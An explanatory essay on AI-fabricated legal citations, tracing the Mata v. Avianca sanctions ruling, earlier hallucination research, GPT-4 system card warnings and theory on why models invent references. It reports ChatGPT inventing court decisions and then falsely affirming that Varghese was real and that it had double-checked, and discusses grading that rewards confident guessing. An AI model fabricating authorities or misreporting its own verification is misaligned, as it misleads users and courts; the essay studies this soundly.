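# Fabricated Legal Citations from AI: A Known Flaw and What Its Deployment Revealed

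## What happened in Mata v. Avianca?

A fabricated legal citation is a reference to a court decision or other legal authority that does not exist. Since 2023, judges in dozens of countries have found such citations in court papers that lawyers and people representing themselves had prepared with AI chatbots. Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury suit in the federal trial court in Manhattan, made the problem widely known. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. His *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) sets out the affair in 51 numbered findings of fact, drawn largely from the lawyers' testimony and sworn statements.

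ChatGPT runs on a large language model. Weiser and Schweber (2023) explained in *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself*, their report of the court hearing, that such a program produces text by calculating which fragments of text should follow others, using a statistical model built from billions of examples. This procedure does not require looking up court decisions. The output can therefore be false or unsupported and still read as if it were true, which is usually called a hallucination.

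A hallucination can do particular damage in law because American judges decide cases partly by following earlier decisions. A lawyer who argues a point of law has to show that some court has already accepted it, or explain why this one should. A citation shows where to find the earlier decision. For example, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)" refers to a 2019 Eleventh Circuit decision at page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter's third series, which prints the decisions of the federal appeals courts. The legal research site Midpage gives the citation for Castel's sanctions ruling as 678 F. Supp. 3d 443 (S.D.N.Y. 2023). That citation leads to the ruling, but the first, as it appeared in the Mata brief, led to the wrong case. No reader could have told the difference from the citations alone. The system works because the opposing lawyer and the judge can each look up a cited decision and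 read it, and can normally assume that it exists.

### From the injury to the fine

Roberto Mata flew from El Salvador to New York with Avianca on 27 August 2019 and claimed that an employee had struck his left knee with a metal serving cart. He first sued in July 2020, but Avianca had filed for bankruptcy that May, and under American law a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which pauses lawsuits against the debtor. After Avianca left bankruptcy, the two sides dropped the first suit, and Mata filed a new one in a New York state court on 2 February 2022. Avianca moved it to federal court and in January 2023 asked Castel to dismiss it, arguing that it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs injuries on international flights, gives a passenger two years to sue, and Mata had filed the new suit almost two and a half years after his flight.

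Steven Schwartz, of the firm Levidow, Levidow & Oberman, had to find an answer. He had practiced law for about thirty years, by his own account only in state courts. He could not appear in this federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers. The firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, and Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he said he had thought was a kind of search engine.

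According to the log of his prompts, he began by asking the program to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had "tolled" (paused) the time limit. It replied with a general discussion that supported his position but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up."

LoDuca filed the resulting brief, *Affirmation in Opposition* (2023), on 1 March. It first argued that New York's three-year limit for negligence claims applied instead of the treaty's two-year limit, citing five decisions from around the country on the power of state courts to hear such claims. It also argued that the bankruptcy had paused the two-year clock, relying mainly on Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, from which it quoted more than 200 words. LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury after reading it for flow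 and grammar, without opening any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers replied on 15 March that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they could find did not support the points at issue. They listed seven by name. The software developer Simon Willison reproduced part of this reply in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (2023). In it, the lawyers said they had searched for Varghese by name and citation and had found nothing resembling it. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it. Neither man ever withdrew the brief.

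Castel's own search also failed. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine of the decisions, and warned that he would dismiss the suit if LoDuca did not comply. LoDuca obtained an extra week by writing that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca filed the affidavit, LoDuca (2023), *Response in Opposition to Motion*, with eight decisions or parts of decisions attached. He stated that he had been unable to locate the ninth, Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, and that six of the others might be incomplete because he had only "what is made available by online database", which he did not name. ChatGPT had written those six, and Willison spotted a button from the ChatGPT screen in the scans of several exhibits. Schwartz had written the affidavit, taken it to LoDuca to sign, and notarised it himself, under a date in January.

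In his *Order to Show Cause* of 4 May, Castel (2023) wrote that he faced "an unprecedented circumstance", listed the six decisions as apparently bogus, and told LoDuca to explain why he should not face sanctions, the penalties a court can impose on a lawyer or a party. No one mentioned ChatGPT until the lawyers responded to this order. In his *Affidavit*, filed on 25 May, Schwartz (2023) named it as the source of all six decisions, ten weeks after Avianca had first said that the cases could not be found. At the hearing on 8 June, LoDuca told the judge that he had done nothing to make sure the cases existed. The judge imposed the fine on 22 June.

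### One invented decision

Varghese looks genuine at first sight. The version attached in April has a docket number, 18-13694, and names three real federal appeals judges, one of them as its author. It cites the correct section of the Bankruptcy Code. The passage in the March brief reads like competent judicial prose and resolves the exact question Schwartz had asked the program, in the way he wanted. An Eleventh Circuit ruling would not have bound a judge in New York, which is in the Second Circuit, but a federal appeals decision squarely in Mata's favor was the strongest support his brief offered.

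Every identifier for the Varghese case proved wrong when checked. The clerk of the Eleventh Circuit told Castel that no party called Varghese had appeared there since the court's electronic filing system began in 2010. The docket number belonged to a case called George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General, and page 1339 of volume 925 fell within a decision of a different appeals court. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis, the two main commercial databases, had the case. One of the three judges, Patrick Higginbotham, sits on the Fifth Circuit, but this was a weak clue because appeals judges sometimes sit as visitors on other courts.

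In March, a lawyer would have needed to look Varghese up to discover the problem. By late April, after the longer text had been filed, reading its opening paragraphs would have been enough. The text begins with Susan Varghese's claim over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes the case of Anish Varghese, whom an airline had refused to board on an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York. He files for one kind of bankruptcy as a tactical move and a little later is in another kind, the airline goes bankrupt in China, and the text stops without a conclusion. Castel took Schwartz through the change of plaintiff at the hearing, as Fortune (2023) reported, and asked him to agree that a passage from one of the fake opinions was "legal gibberish".

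Varghese also contains faulty citations of its own. Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp. is a fabricated citation, like Varghese itself. The case does not exist, and the citation given for it belongs to Gibbs v. Maxwell House. Other citations misrepresent real authorities. Varghese cites In re Rimstat, with the correct name and citation, in a discussion of bankruptcy stays, but the real decision concerns sanctions for misconduct by lawyers and does not discuss stays. Varghese also includes a false quotation about the purpose of the Montreal Convention, attributed to El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng, a real 1999 Supreme Court decision that does not contain those words.

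Some errors fall between these types. The real Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines, which the Supreme Court decided in 1996, concerned damages for the loss of a relative's companionship. The invented case has the same name but a 2008 date, a different court and a holding about bankruptcy.

Someone checking a brief can expose a fabricated citation within a minute or so by typing it into a database. Rimstat and Tseng would both pass that test, so the checker has to open and read the decision to catch the error. Castel also found problems beyond the six fakes, as only one of the existing authorities in the March brief fully supported the point for which LoDuca had cited it, and one other did so in part.

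### Why the judge found bad faith

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper, files it or later argues from it certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing the law. A lawyer does not break the rule merely by misreading a precedent or arguing a theory that is unlikely to succeed. But an invented decision does not meet this standard, because it is neither existing law nor a ground for changing it.

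Castel wrote at the start of his opinion that there was nothing inherently improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool. He faulted the lawyers for citing cases they had not checked, and also for standing by those cases after their opponent, and then Castel himself, questioned whether they existed.

The second fault mattered so much because Castel, not Avianca, began the sanctions proceedings. When an opposing party asks for sanctions under Rule 11, the lawyer gets 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, and if he does neither, the judge may penalise him for conduct that was merely unreasonable. The lawyer gets no grace period when the judge raises the matter himself, so Second Circuit precedent required Castel to find subjective bad faith. This meant that the lawyer had to have known he was doing wrong, or to have been aware of a high probability that something was false and deliberately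 avoided confirming it.

Castel based his finding that Schwartz acted in bad faith on Schwartz's conduct in April. By the time Schwartz prepared his affidavit that month, he had searched for the full text of Varghese without finding it and had read Avianca's reply. He testified that he had understood the April orders to mean that the judge could not find the cases either. His affidavit still presented Varghese as a real decision, without mentioning any of this. "Poor and sloppy research" would have been merely unreasonable, Castel wrote, but Schwartz had consciously avoided the truth.

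Schwartz's later explanations made his position worse. He swore in May that he had used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but conceded at the hearing that he had done no other research, because his attempt to use the firm's own database had failed. He also produced screenshots in which he had typed "Is varghese a real case" and ChatGPT had answered yes and said it had double-checked. Willison pointed out that it had no means of double-checking anything. In May Schwartz offered the screenshots as evidence that the program had misled him, but in June he said that he had asked the question only after the order of 4 May, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel counted the shifting accounts as further evidence of bad faith.

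Castel held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith when he signed the March brief, before the cover-up began. An inadequate inquiry might have been only unreasonable, but LoDuca had made none at all, despite knowing that his colleague Schwartz was unfamiliar with federal law. He later swore to the April affidavit without any basis for doing so and falsely claimed to be on vacation. Schwartz's bad faith at the time of the March filing is less certain, because his testimony left it unclear whether his failed search for Varghese came before or after it. Still, Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after Avianca's reply or the April orders. On Castel's own account of the law, it is hard to see how he could have sanctioned Schwartz for the March brief alone, unless that search had come first.

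The two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable for the modest $5,000 penalty. They also had to send the ruling to Mata and to each real judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel had to choose the least severe sanction that would deter a repetition, and he took into account the lawyers' remorse, their clean disciplinary records, the absence of any financial motive and the heavy publicity. He did not order them to pay Avianca's legal costs because Avianca had not asked for that, and he did not order an apology because he considered a compelled apology insincere.

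### Why Mata lost

Castel (2023) dismissed Mata's claim the same day in a separate ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, because the Convention's two-year limit had expired on 28 August 2021, about five months before Mata sued. New York's three-year limit did not apply because the Second Circuit had held in 2021 that the Convention displaces state law on claims within its scope. Avianca's bankruptcy did not extend the deadline either, because courts in that circuit treat the two-year limit as a condition of having a claim at all, which a bankruptcy stay does not pause.

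The invented cases had no visible effect on the dismissal. Castel did not mention ChatGPT or name any of the fake decisions in his ruling. He referred once to "certain authorities" on the power of state courts to hear Convention claims and answered the argument on its merits, explaining that a state court may hear a federal claim but must still apply federal law. In April he had threatened to dismiss the case for failure to produce the decisions, but he did not rely on that ground.

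Mata's prospects would have been poor even with an honest brief. With real research, his lawyers would have found Ireland v. AMR, a 2014 decision from a neighbouring federal trial court, in which a plaintiff had made the same argument about a bankruptcy stay and lost. That decision did not bind Castel, so the lawyers could have argued that it was wrong.

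## What was known about fabricated references before the brief was filed?

When LoDuca filed the Mata brief on 1 March 2023, researchers had been measuring invented content in machine-written text for several years. But someone could know that language models make things up without knowing that they make up references, how often their legal references were false, or that a lawyer might file them unread. The evidence that existed in March 2023 is strong for some of these points and very thin for the rest.

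### Invented content

Early research concentrated on summarization, because a reader can compare a summary with the original document and see what the program has added. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had human annotators judge summaries from several systems, and the annotators found substantial hallucinated content in the output of every system. Summaries from systems first trained on large amounts of general text were more faithful but still contained hallucinations.

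*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that about 30% of the entities (names, places and the like) in a leading system's summaries were hallucinations. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) cites an analysis of three systems by Falke and colleagues, who found hallucinated content in 25% of the summaries. The two figures are not comparable because the first counts entities and the second counts whole summaries. The survey also notes that a summary with much invented content can still score well on ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary. A developer who checked only that score could have missed the problem.

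In this research, a hallucination is anything the source document does not support, even if it is true, so 30% is not an error rate. The studies also do not cover Schwartz's situation, because he asked a question without supplying a document.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test from September 2021, comes closer to his situation. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including law, that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. The best model tested answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for humans. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and the researchers concluded that making models bigger was less promising for improving truthfulness than training them differently. But the test measures whether models repeat falsehoods that people already believe, whereas ChatGPT invented Varghese v. China Southern Airlines.

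So by the end of 2021, anyone working on language models had good reason to know that the models produced falsehoods. There were figures on this, but none of them counted fabricated references.

### Invented references

Computer programs were producing fake references long before ChatGPT. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE withdrew 120 papers that software had generated, including fake references. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey of 21 risks written mostly at the AI laboratory DeepMind, recalled the episode and warned that people could build similar tools with language models. They were thinking of deliberate fraud, though, whereas Schwartz wanted a real case.

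The survey comes closest to Schwartz's problem in a short dialogue that the researchers made up as an illustration rather than observed from a model. A user complains of constantly fighting with their wife, and the model answers that recent research, "(VanDjik, 2021)", shows "physical escalation" helping in 65% of cases. The researchers labelled this "fabricated information that may lead users to cause harm". So by December 2021, they could use an invented study, with an author and a year, as an example of a persuasive falsehood. But their discussion of it concerns models that endorse harmful behavior, not whether models' sources can be trusted.

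Real examples came in November 2022 with Galactica, a language model that Meta had trained on scientific literature. The paper describing it, *Galactica* (2022), presents citation as a selling point. The developers marked citations in the training text with a special symbol so that a researcher could enter a passage and have the model predict which work to cite. They reported that this worked better than search-based methods they had tuned for the same job. Meta withdrew the model that same month. According to *Agentic publications* (2025), the model had been confidently producing incorrect information and fake citations. This account is second-hand and gives no count, so it is evidence that the problem appeared in public use but not of how common it was.

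The developers' good result is compatible with the fake citations. A search-based system chooses from existing works, so even its wrong answers are real publications. A model that writes the citation itself may be right more often and still invent some of its wrong answers. Comparing accuracy would not show this difference, which matters a great deal in court, though hardly on a benchmark.

Galactica is the best evidence that people knew about fabricated references before Mata. At least three months before the brief was filed, the same fault appeared in this product from one of the largest technology companies, though in science rather than law. Researchers who followed language models could have seen that it might also affect case law, but a personal injury lawyer in New York had little reason to have heard of the episode.

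### Legal work

Researchers had already considered whether a language model could write a legal brief. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, the model would have to extract a legal rule from the case law, know whether later courts had overruled it, and work it into a persuasive argument. The report includes a real exchange with GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, to show that models at the time failed at much simpler legal reasoning. In the passage on argument, the model works from "retrieved legal standards", meaning rules that a search has already found. The danger it describes is relying on a real case that is no longer good law.

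Weidinger and colleagues dealt with harm more directly. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and classed material harm from false information "e.g. in medicine or law" as observed, calling it "a well-documented problem". Someone could quote that line to show that the flaw in Mata was well documented, so the evidence behind it matters.

Weidinger and colleagues had less evidence than their wording suggests, and they used the identical sentence for other observed risks, such as leaks of private information. Their one example under this heading is medical. Practitioners testing a chatbot based on GPT-3 asked whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and the chatbot answered, "I think you should". For law, they suggested only that false advice about owning drugs or weapons might lead someone to commit a crime unwittingly or lose money. They had in mind a member of the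 public who follows bad advice, not a lawyer who passes invented authority on to a judge. Researchers had documented that models gave false and dangerous answers, but not that those answers had caused harm in a legal case.

In February 2023, a lawyer seems to have had no published figure to consult on how often models invented legal citations. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), which appeared ten months after the brief, claims to present "the first systematic evidence" of legal hallucinations in publicly available models. That claim does not rule out earlier private tests by a developer.

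### What the public was told

General warnings were easy to find. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it said that the program "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It added that this was hard to fix, partly because one stage of the training had no "source of truth". The World Economic Forum (2022) repeated both points for a general audience in December. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, described the many experiments that AI specialists had posted on Twitter. It concluded that ChatGPT wrote with more finesse than earlier models but shared their weaknesses.

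The bluntest of these warnings came on 24 January 2023, five weeks before the brief, when Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) told readers that ChatGPT "can't distinguish fact from fiction" and has no way to judge accuracy. This goes further than OpenAI's "sometimes", which suggests occasional lapses in a program that can usually tell the difference.

A lawyer who followed the news could therefore have known before 1 March that ChatGPT's answers might be false. It would have been harder to learn from these warnings that its sources might be false too, because the sentence that OpenAI published and others repeated was about "answers". A careful person who distrusts an answer usually asks what it is based on and then checks that basis. In Schwartz's case, ChatGPT produced the fabricated cases when he asked for the basis. Looking them up, as his profession required anyway, would still have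 protected him. But someone who knew only OpenAI's warning might have been reassured by a page of named cases.

### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI published a much fuller account of the danger in March 2023, too late for the brief. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) introduced a more capable successor to the model behind ChatGPT and came with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and what it has done about them. The card mentions internal testing on 10 March, the report labels one version of the model "March 14", and the references include a web page that OpenAI consulted on 17 March. These dates put publication about two weeks after LoDuca filed the brief and roughly six weeks before he filed the April affidavit with the invented decisions attached. Schwartz could therefore have read the card before he wrote the affidavit.

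OpenAI's knowledge predated the document. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and that month the company began recruiting outside experts, including some in law, to look for faults. By early 2023, it had also collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them to train the new model. It did not disclose whether any of those answers contained invented court cases.

The card defines hallucination as a tendency to "produce content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", citing Maynez and colleagues and Lin and colleagues. It distinguishes two kinds. In a closed-domain hallucination, the user tells the model to work only from a given text and the model adds something that is not in it, as in the summarization studies. In an open-domain hallucination, the model confidently makes a false claim about the world without being given such a text. Varghese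 is an open-domain hallucination.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations in its internal tests, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. Because these figures measure improvement over an earlier model, users cannot tell from them how often GPT-4's answers will be wrong. The figures also do not separate legal citations from other facts.

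According to the card, overreliance "occurs when users excessively trust and depend on the model", so that mistakes go unnoticed. OpenAI wrote that users may stop looking for errors, fail to supervise the model properly for the task, or use it in a field they do not know well enough to spot mistakes. The last closely describes Schwartz, a state-court lawyer with a question about an aviation treaty and federal bankruptcy law. OpenAI also warned that the model makes up facts and may "double-down on incorrect information", and that an authoritative tone or accurate details can make its errors more convincing. Both warnings fit the invented Varghese decision, which included real judges and a correct section of the Bankruptcy Code. When Schwartz asked whether the case was genuine, ChatGPT's replies affirmed that it was.

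Fifteen months earlier, Weidinger and colleagues had described overreliance only as an anticipated risk that needed further analysis. They expected it to arise because people treat a program that converses fluently as if it were human and so overestimate its competence. By his own account, Schwartz made a different mistake, taking ChatGPT for a kind of search engine.

### Why better models might do more harm

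The card describes as counterintuitive the idea that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful. Users find that a model is right on subjects they know, then trust it on subjects they do not know. Weidinger and colleagues had made nearly the same argument in 2021, suggesting that a model that is right 99% of the time may be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it heavily.

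A more accurate model lets through more errors than a less accurate one only if people check its answers less often, and the difference may have to be large. Suppose that checking an answer always exposes an error. A model that is right half the time gives 50 wrong answers in every 100, and if its users check 99% of its answers, half an error gets through on average. A model that is right 99% of the time gives one wrong answer in every 100. If its users have stopped checking, that error gets through, which is twice as many as with the worse model. But if users of the worse model check only 90% of its answers, five errors get through. With these numbers, the better model does worse only if people check more than 98% of the worse model's answers.

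The argument is stronger if trust also leads people to use a model for more serious work. Few lawyers would risk a client's case on a program that is wrong half the time, but they may let one that is nearly always right draft briefs, where one error can do more harm than fifty in idle conversation. The claim is plausible, but it depends on how much less people check and how much more harmful the errors become, and neither Weidinger and colleagues nor OpenAI quantified either. The Mata brief is not a good example, because ChatGPT still ran on a GPT-3.5 model when Schwartz used it, and he did not claim that a long run of correct answers had led him to trust it.

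According to the card, OpenAI relied partly on "hedging language", in which the model expresses doubt about its own answer. Some of the company's early studies suggested that this could backfire because users came to trust a model that seemed cautious, and the card adds that users might pay less attention to such cues over time. OpenAI also asked outside developers who built products on the model to explain its limits to their customers. But ChatGPT was OpenAI's own product, so a lawyer using it had no outside developer to explain those limits.

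Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI predicted that GPT-4 would in time affect jobs that take years of training, "such as legal services". Together with the passages on invented facts and overreliance, this comes close to a forecast of what happened in Mata. OpenAI described how a professional might come to file false material but cited no case in which one had, though the Mata brief was already in the court's records by then.

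### The bar exam result

Lawyers who opened the *GPT-4 Technical Report* would have read about the model's bar exam score before any warning about hallucinations. The abstract says that GPT-4 passed a simulated version of the exam, which American lawyers take to qualify, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. It mentions factual accuracy only as something that training had improved. The word "hallucinations" first appears in the introduction, and the full discussion comes in the system card, after the appendices. The advice to take "great care" in high-stakes settings was sound, but it was less specific than the exam score, which American lawyers could readily understand.

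OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which it placed at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, at about the 10th. The GPT-4 score cannot explain the Mata brief, because it came out two weeks after LoDuca filed the brief, and Schwartz did not give it as a reason for trusting ChatGPT. He had relied on a model related to GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 score may have encouraged other lawyers to trust ChatGPT later in 2023.

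The score would have been a poor guide even if it had come out sooner. The bar exam consists of multiple-choice questions, essays, and practical exercises that come with the necessary legal materials, so a candidate can do very well without having to find a real case.

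## Why do language models invent case citations?

ChatGPT produced the citation for the invented Varghese decision, "925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019)", a few characters at a time. A language model works in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. It uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of the likely tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

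The parts of a citation appear in the same order so often in training text that a model can learn that order almost perfectly. It can also learn looser patterns, such as the tendency for higher volume numbers to go with later years. The Varghese citation fits this pattern too, since volume 925 contains decisions from 2019.

No such pattern connects the name of a case to its exact volume and page. Those numbers depend on when the court ruled and how much else the publisher had to print. A model can reliably recall them only if training has stored that combination in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that also encode everything else it has learned. Otherwise, the calculation still yields probabilities and the program still picks a token. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has narrowed a citation down to 10 equally likely volumes and 1,000 equally likely pages. It would pick the right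 pair about once in 10,000 attempts, and nearly all the wrong answers would look just as plausible.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a similar example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They asked three chatbots for the title of first author Adam Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong. DeepSeek's answer placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and Llama's at MIT in 2007, but Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

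Kalai and his colleagues argue that generating text one token at a time is not itself to blame, because any way of assigning probabilities to whole documents can be rewritten as a way of assigning them to the next token. Statistically, they argue, producing one word at a time matters no more for a model than it does for a human speaker. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) allow that limits on computation may matter, since a model can begin a sentence that has no true ending. Once ChatGPT had written the name Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, no volume and page could have made the citation correct. It would have had to retract the name, but Kalai and Vempala note that models are unlikely to write "actually never mind, I have no idea" because their training text lacks such retractions. Legal writing leaves them out because lawyers and judges delete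 their false starts before anyone else reads them.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a language model must invent things even if its training data is perfect. Their theorem applies to base models, which have learned to predict text from a large collection (pretraining) but have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The theorem assumes that the training documents are an independent sample from a world that does not change, that each document states at most one fact, and that every stated fact is true. It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so knowing some gives no clue to the others, and that plausible falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. In the simplest version, all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in future text. The theorem also depends on the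 model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match, on average, how often statements occur. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction.

The argument is that a finite collection of training text leaves out some true facts that will appear in later text. A calibrated model has to reserve roughly the right amount of probability for these missing facts. But it cannot distinguish them from the far more numerous falsehoods that resemble them, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. The model therefore generates falsehoods at a rate close to the probability it reserved.

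To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the facts that appear exactly once in the training data and divide by the number of documents. If many facts have turned up only once, many more have probably not turned up at all. The facts seen once are therefore a gauge of what the collection lacks, and the model need not get those particular facts wrong. With at least 99% probability, the theorem gives this minimum:

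hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of documents)

In an example with invented numbers, a million documents each cite one obscure trial-court decision. Of these decisions, 200,000 are cited once, and another 50,000 are cited 16 times each. The decisions cited once account for 20% of the citations (200,000 ÷ 1,000,000), even though they make up 80% of the different decisions. If there are a million plausible false citations for every real one, the formula's third term is 0.0003 and its fourth is 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model must then invent at least 19% of the citations it generates. If its miscalibration is 0.15, the minimum drops to about 4%.

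Without the assumption of equal frequencies, the third term is multiplied by the number of documents, which raises it from 0.0003 to 300 and leaves no meaningful minimum. *Innovation* (2026) notes more generally that this weaker version of the bound becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the set of unseen statements.

Kalai and Vempala mention the $5,000 fine in Mata on their first page, but doubt that their theorem explains invented references. Authors, universities and online indexes repeat the titles of publications, so few titles should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and Vempala instead suspect limited capacity, since a model has to fit so much else into the same parameters. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the Nature version of the 2025 paper, also suggests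 that neural networks may store references poorly. It notes that a database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable.

Their examples are books and articles, and court decisions may differ. Later opinions cite a leading Supreme Court case thousands of times but never cite many trial-court rulings. People who assemble training collections also remove duplicates. The theorem could therefore matter more for obscure rulings than for journal articles, but neither paper measures how often court decisions appear in a training collection.

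The theorem also leaves out prompts, which makes it a poor match for Mata. Schwartz wanted any case that supported his argument, not an obscure decision he had already heard of. The 2025 paper extends the theory to prompts and to training data that include "I don't know". It compares writing an answer with the simpler task of deciding whether a proposed answer is valid. Any language model can be used for the simpler task by treating answers above a certain probability as valid and the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on a test that is half valid answers and half random errors, provided that wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. Under these conditions, a model that misjudges 10% of the test items would produce false answers at least about 20% of the time. The result holds whatever causes the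 misjudgments, so it covers references that a model has stored badly as well as those missing from its training data.

### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. This post-training can make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI found with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, and the theoretical minimum then constrains its error rate much less. In principle, the model could learn to admit ignorance, but Kalai and his colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this.

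Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns it 0. If the benchmark instead deducts 3 points for each error, the same guess averages 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so the model does better to abstain. In general, if the penalty is L points, guessing scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds L ÷ (1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, and the Nature version corrects this.) A lawyer might want a much higher threshold. If one invented case does as much harm as 99 correct citations do good, the model should cite a case only when it is more than 99% likely to be right.

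The grading method can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, but subtracting a point for each error gives it about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

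Kalai and his colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank an admission of ignorance below an answer with factual errors. Under the usual marking, a model that admits it cannot name a case scores the same as one that invents Varghese, and a guess will occasionally be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk with the same title as the preprint, Vempala (2025) argues that treating uncertainty this way destroys the calibration that pretraining produced and encourages confident guessing.

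It is harder to establish how far grading has caused the problem. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, and the system abstained if the model judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted for each error. A developer who chose models by accuracy would therefore have a reason to reject a remedy that made them more reliable. The experiment does not show that any developer did so, and the benchmark review covers leaderboards from 2025, two years after the Mata brief.

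The researchers also tried stating the grading rule in the question. The models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose, but they still answered too often. Under rules equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher.

### What a search adds

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the user's question into a query, searches a collection such as a database of judgments, and adds the best-matching passages to the prompt. The model then bases its answer on those passages and can copy a case's volume and page from them instead of recalling these from its parameters. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make things up when it works from a given source, since a program could compare the answer with the source and discard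 whatever did not match.

Such a system can still fail. If Schwartz had put his question to one, it should have found Ireland v. AMR, among others, which rejected the argument he was making. But the search could have missed that decision because the collection did not include it or because the query used different words. The model would then have had to report that it found nothing or guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy grading rewards guessing even when a model can search.

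The search could also return a real decision on the wrong subject, such as one about a bankruptcy stay when the dispute is about a contract, and the model might cite it if it found nothing better. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested language models on American case law and found that they often chose a wrong holding when the right one was missing.

Even if the search found Ireland, the model could misread it. Judges often set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it. If the system retrieves only that argument, the model may present it as the court's own view. Looking up the citation in a database would not expose this mistake.

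### Could a system avoid inventing citations?

The 2025 paper states that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Its counterexample is a simple program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers whatever those two cover and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala had also warned readers not to take their theorem as proof of inevitability. People sometimes cite this research as proof that hallucinations will never go away. Librarians at Illinois Tech, who list the 2025 paper among their sources, wrote that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable, even if their frequency can be reduced".

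In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim that a language model used for all kinds of problems must sometimes be wrong. They define hallucination as a mismatch between a model's output and a computable function that gives the right answers, and use learning theory to show that no language model can learn every such function. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) objects that such errors can still be very rare, and that even errors on infinitely many possible inputs need not be an obstacle in practice.

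Checking that a case exists is also much easier than solving every computable problem. Courts have issued a finite number of decisions, and a program can look up 925 F.3d 1339 and delete the citation if the case printed there has a different name. This would have stopped Varghese without any improvement in the language model, but not the citation within Varghese to In re Rimstat, a real decision that does not discuss the subject it is cited for. If its database were incomplete, the program would also delete some genuine citations.

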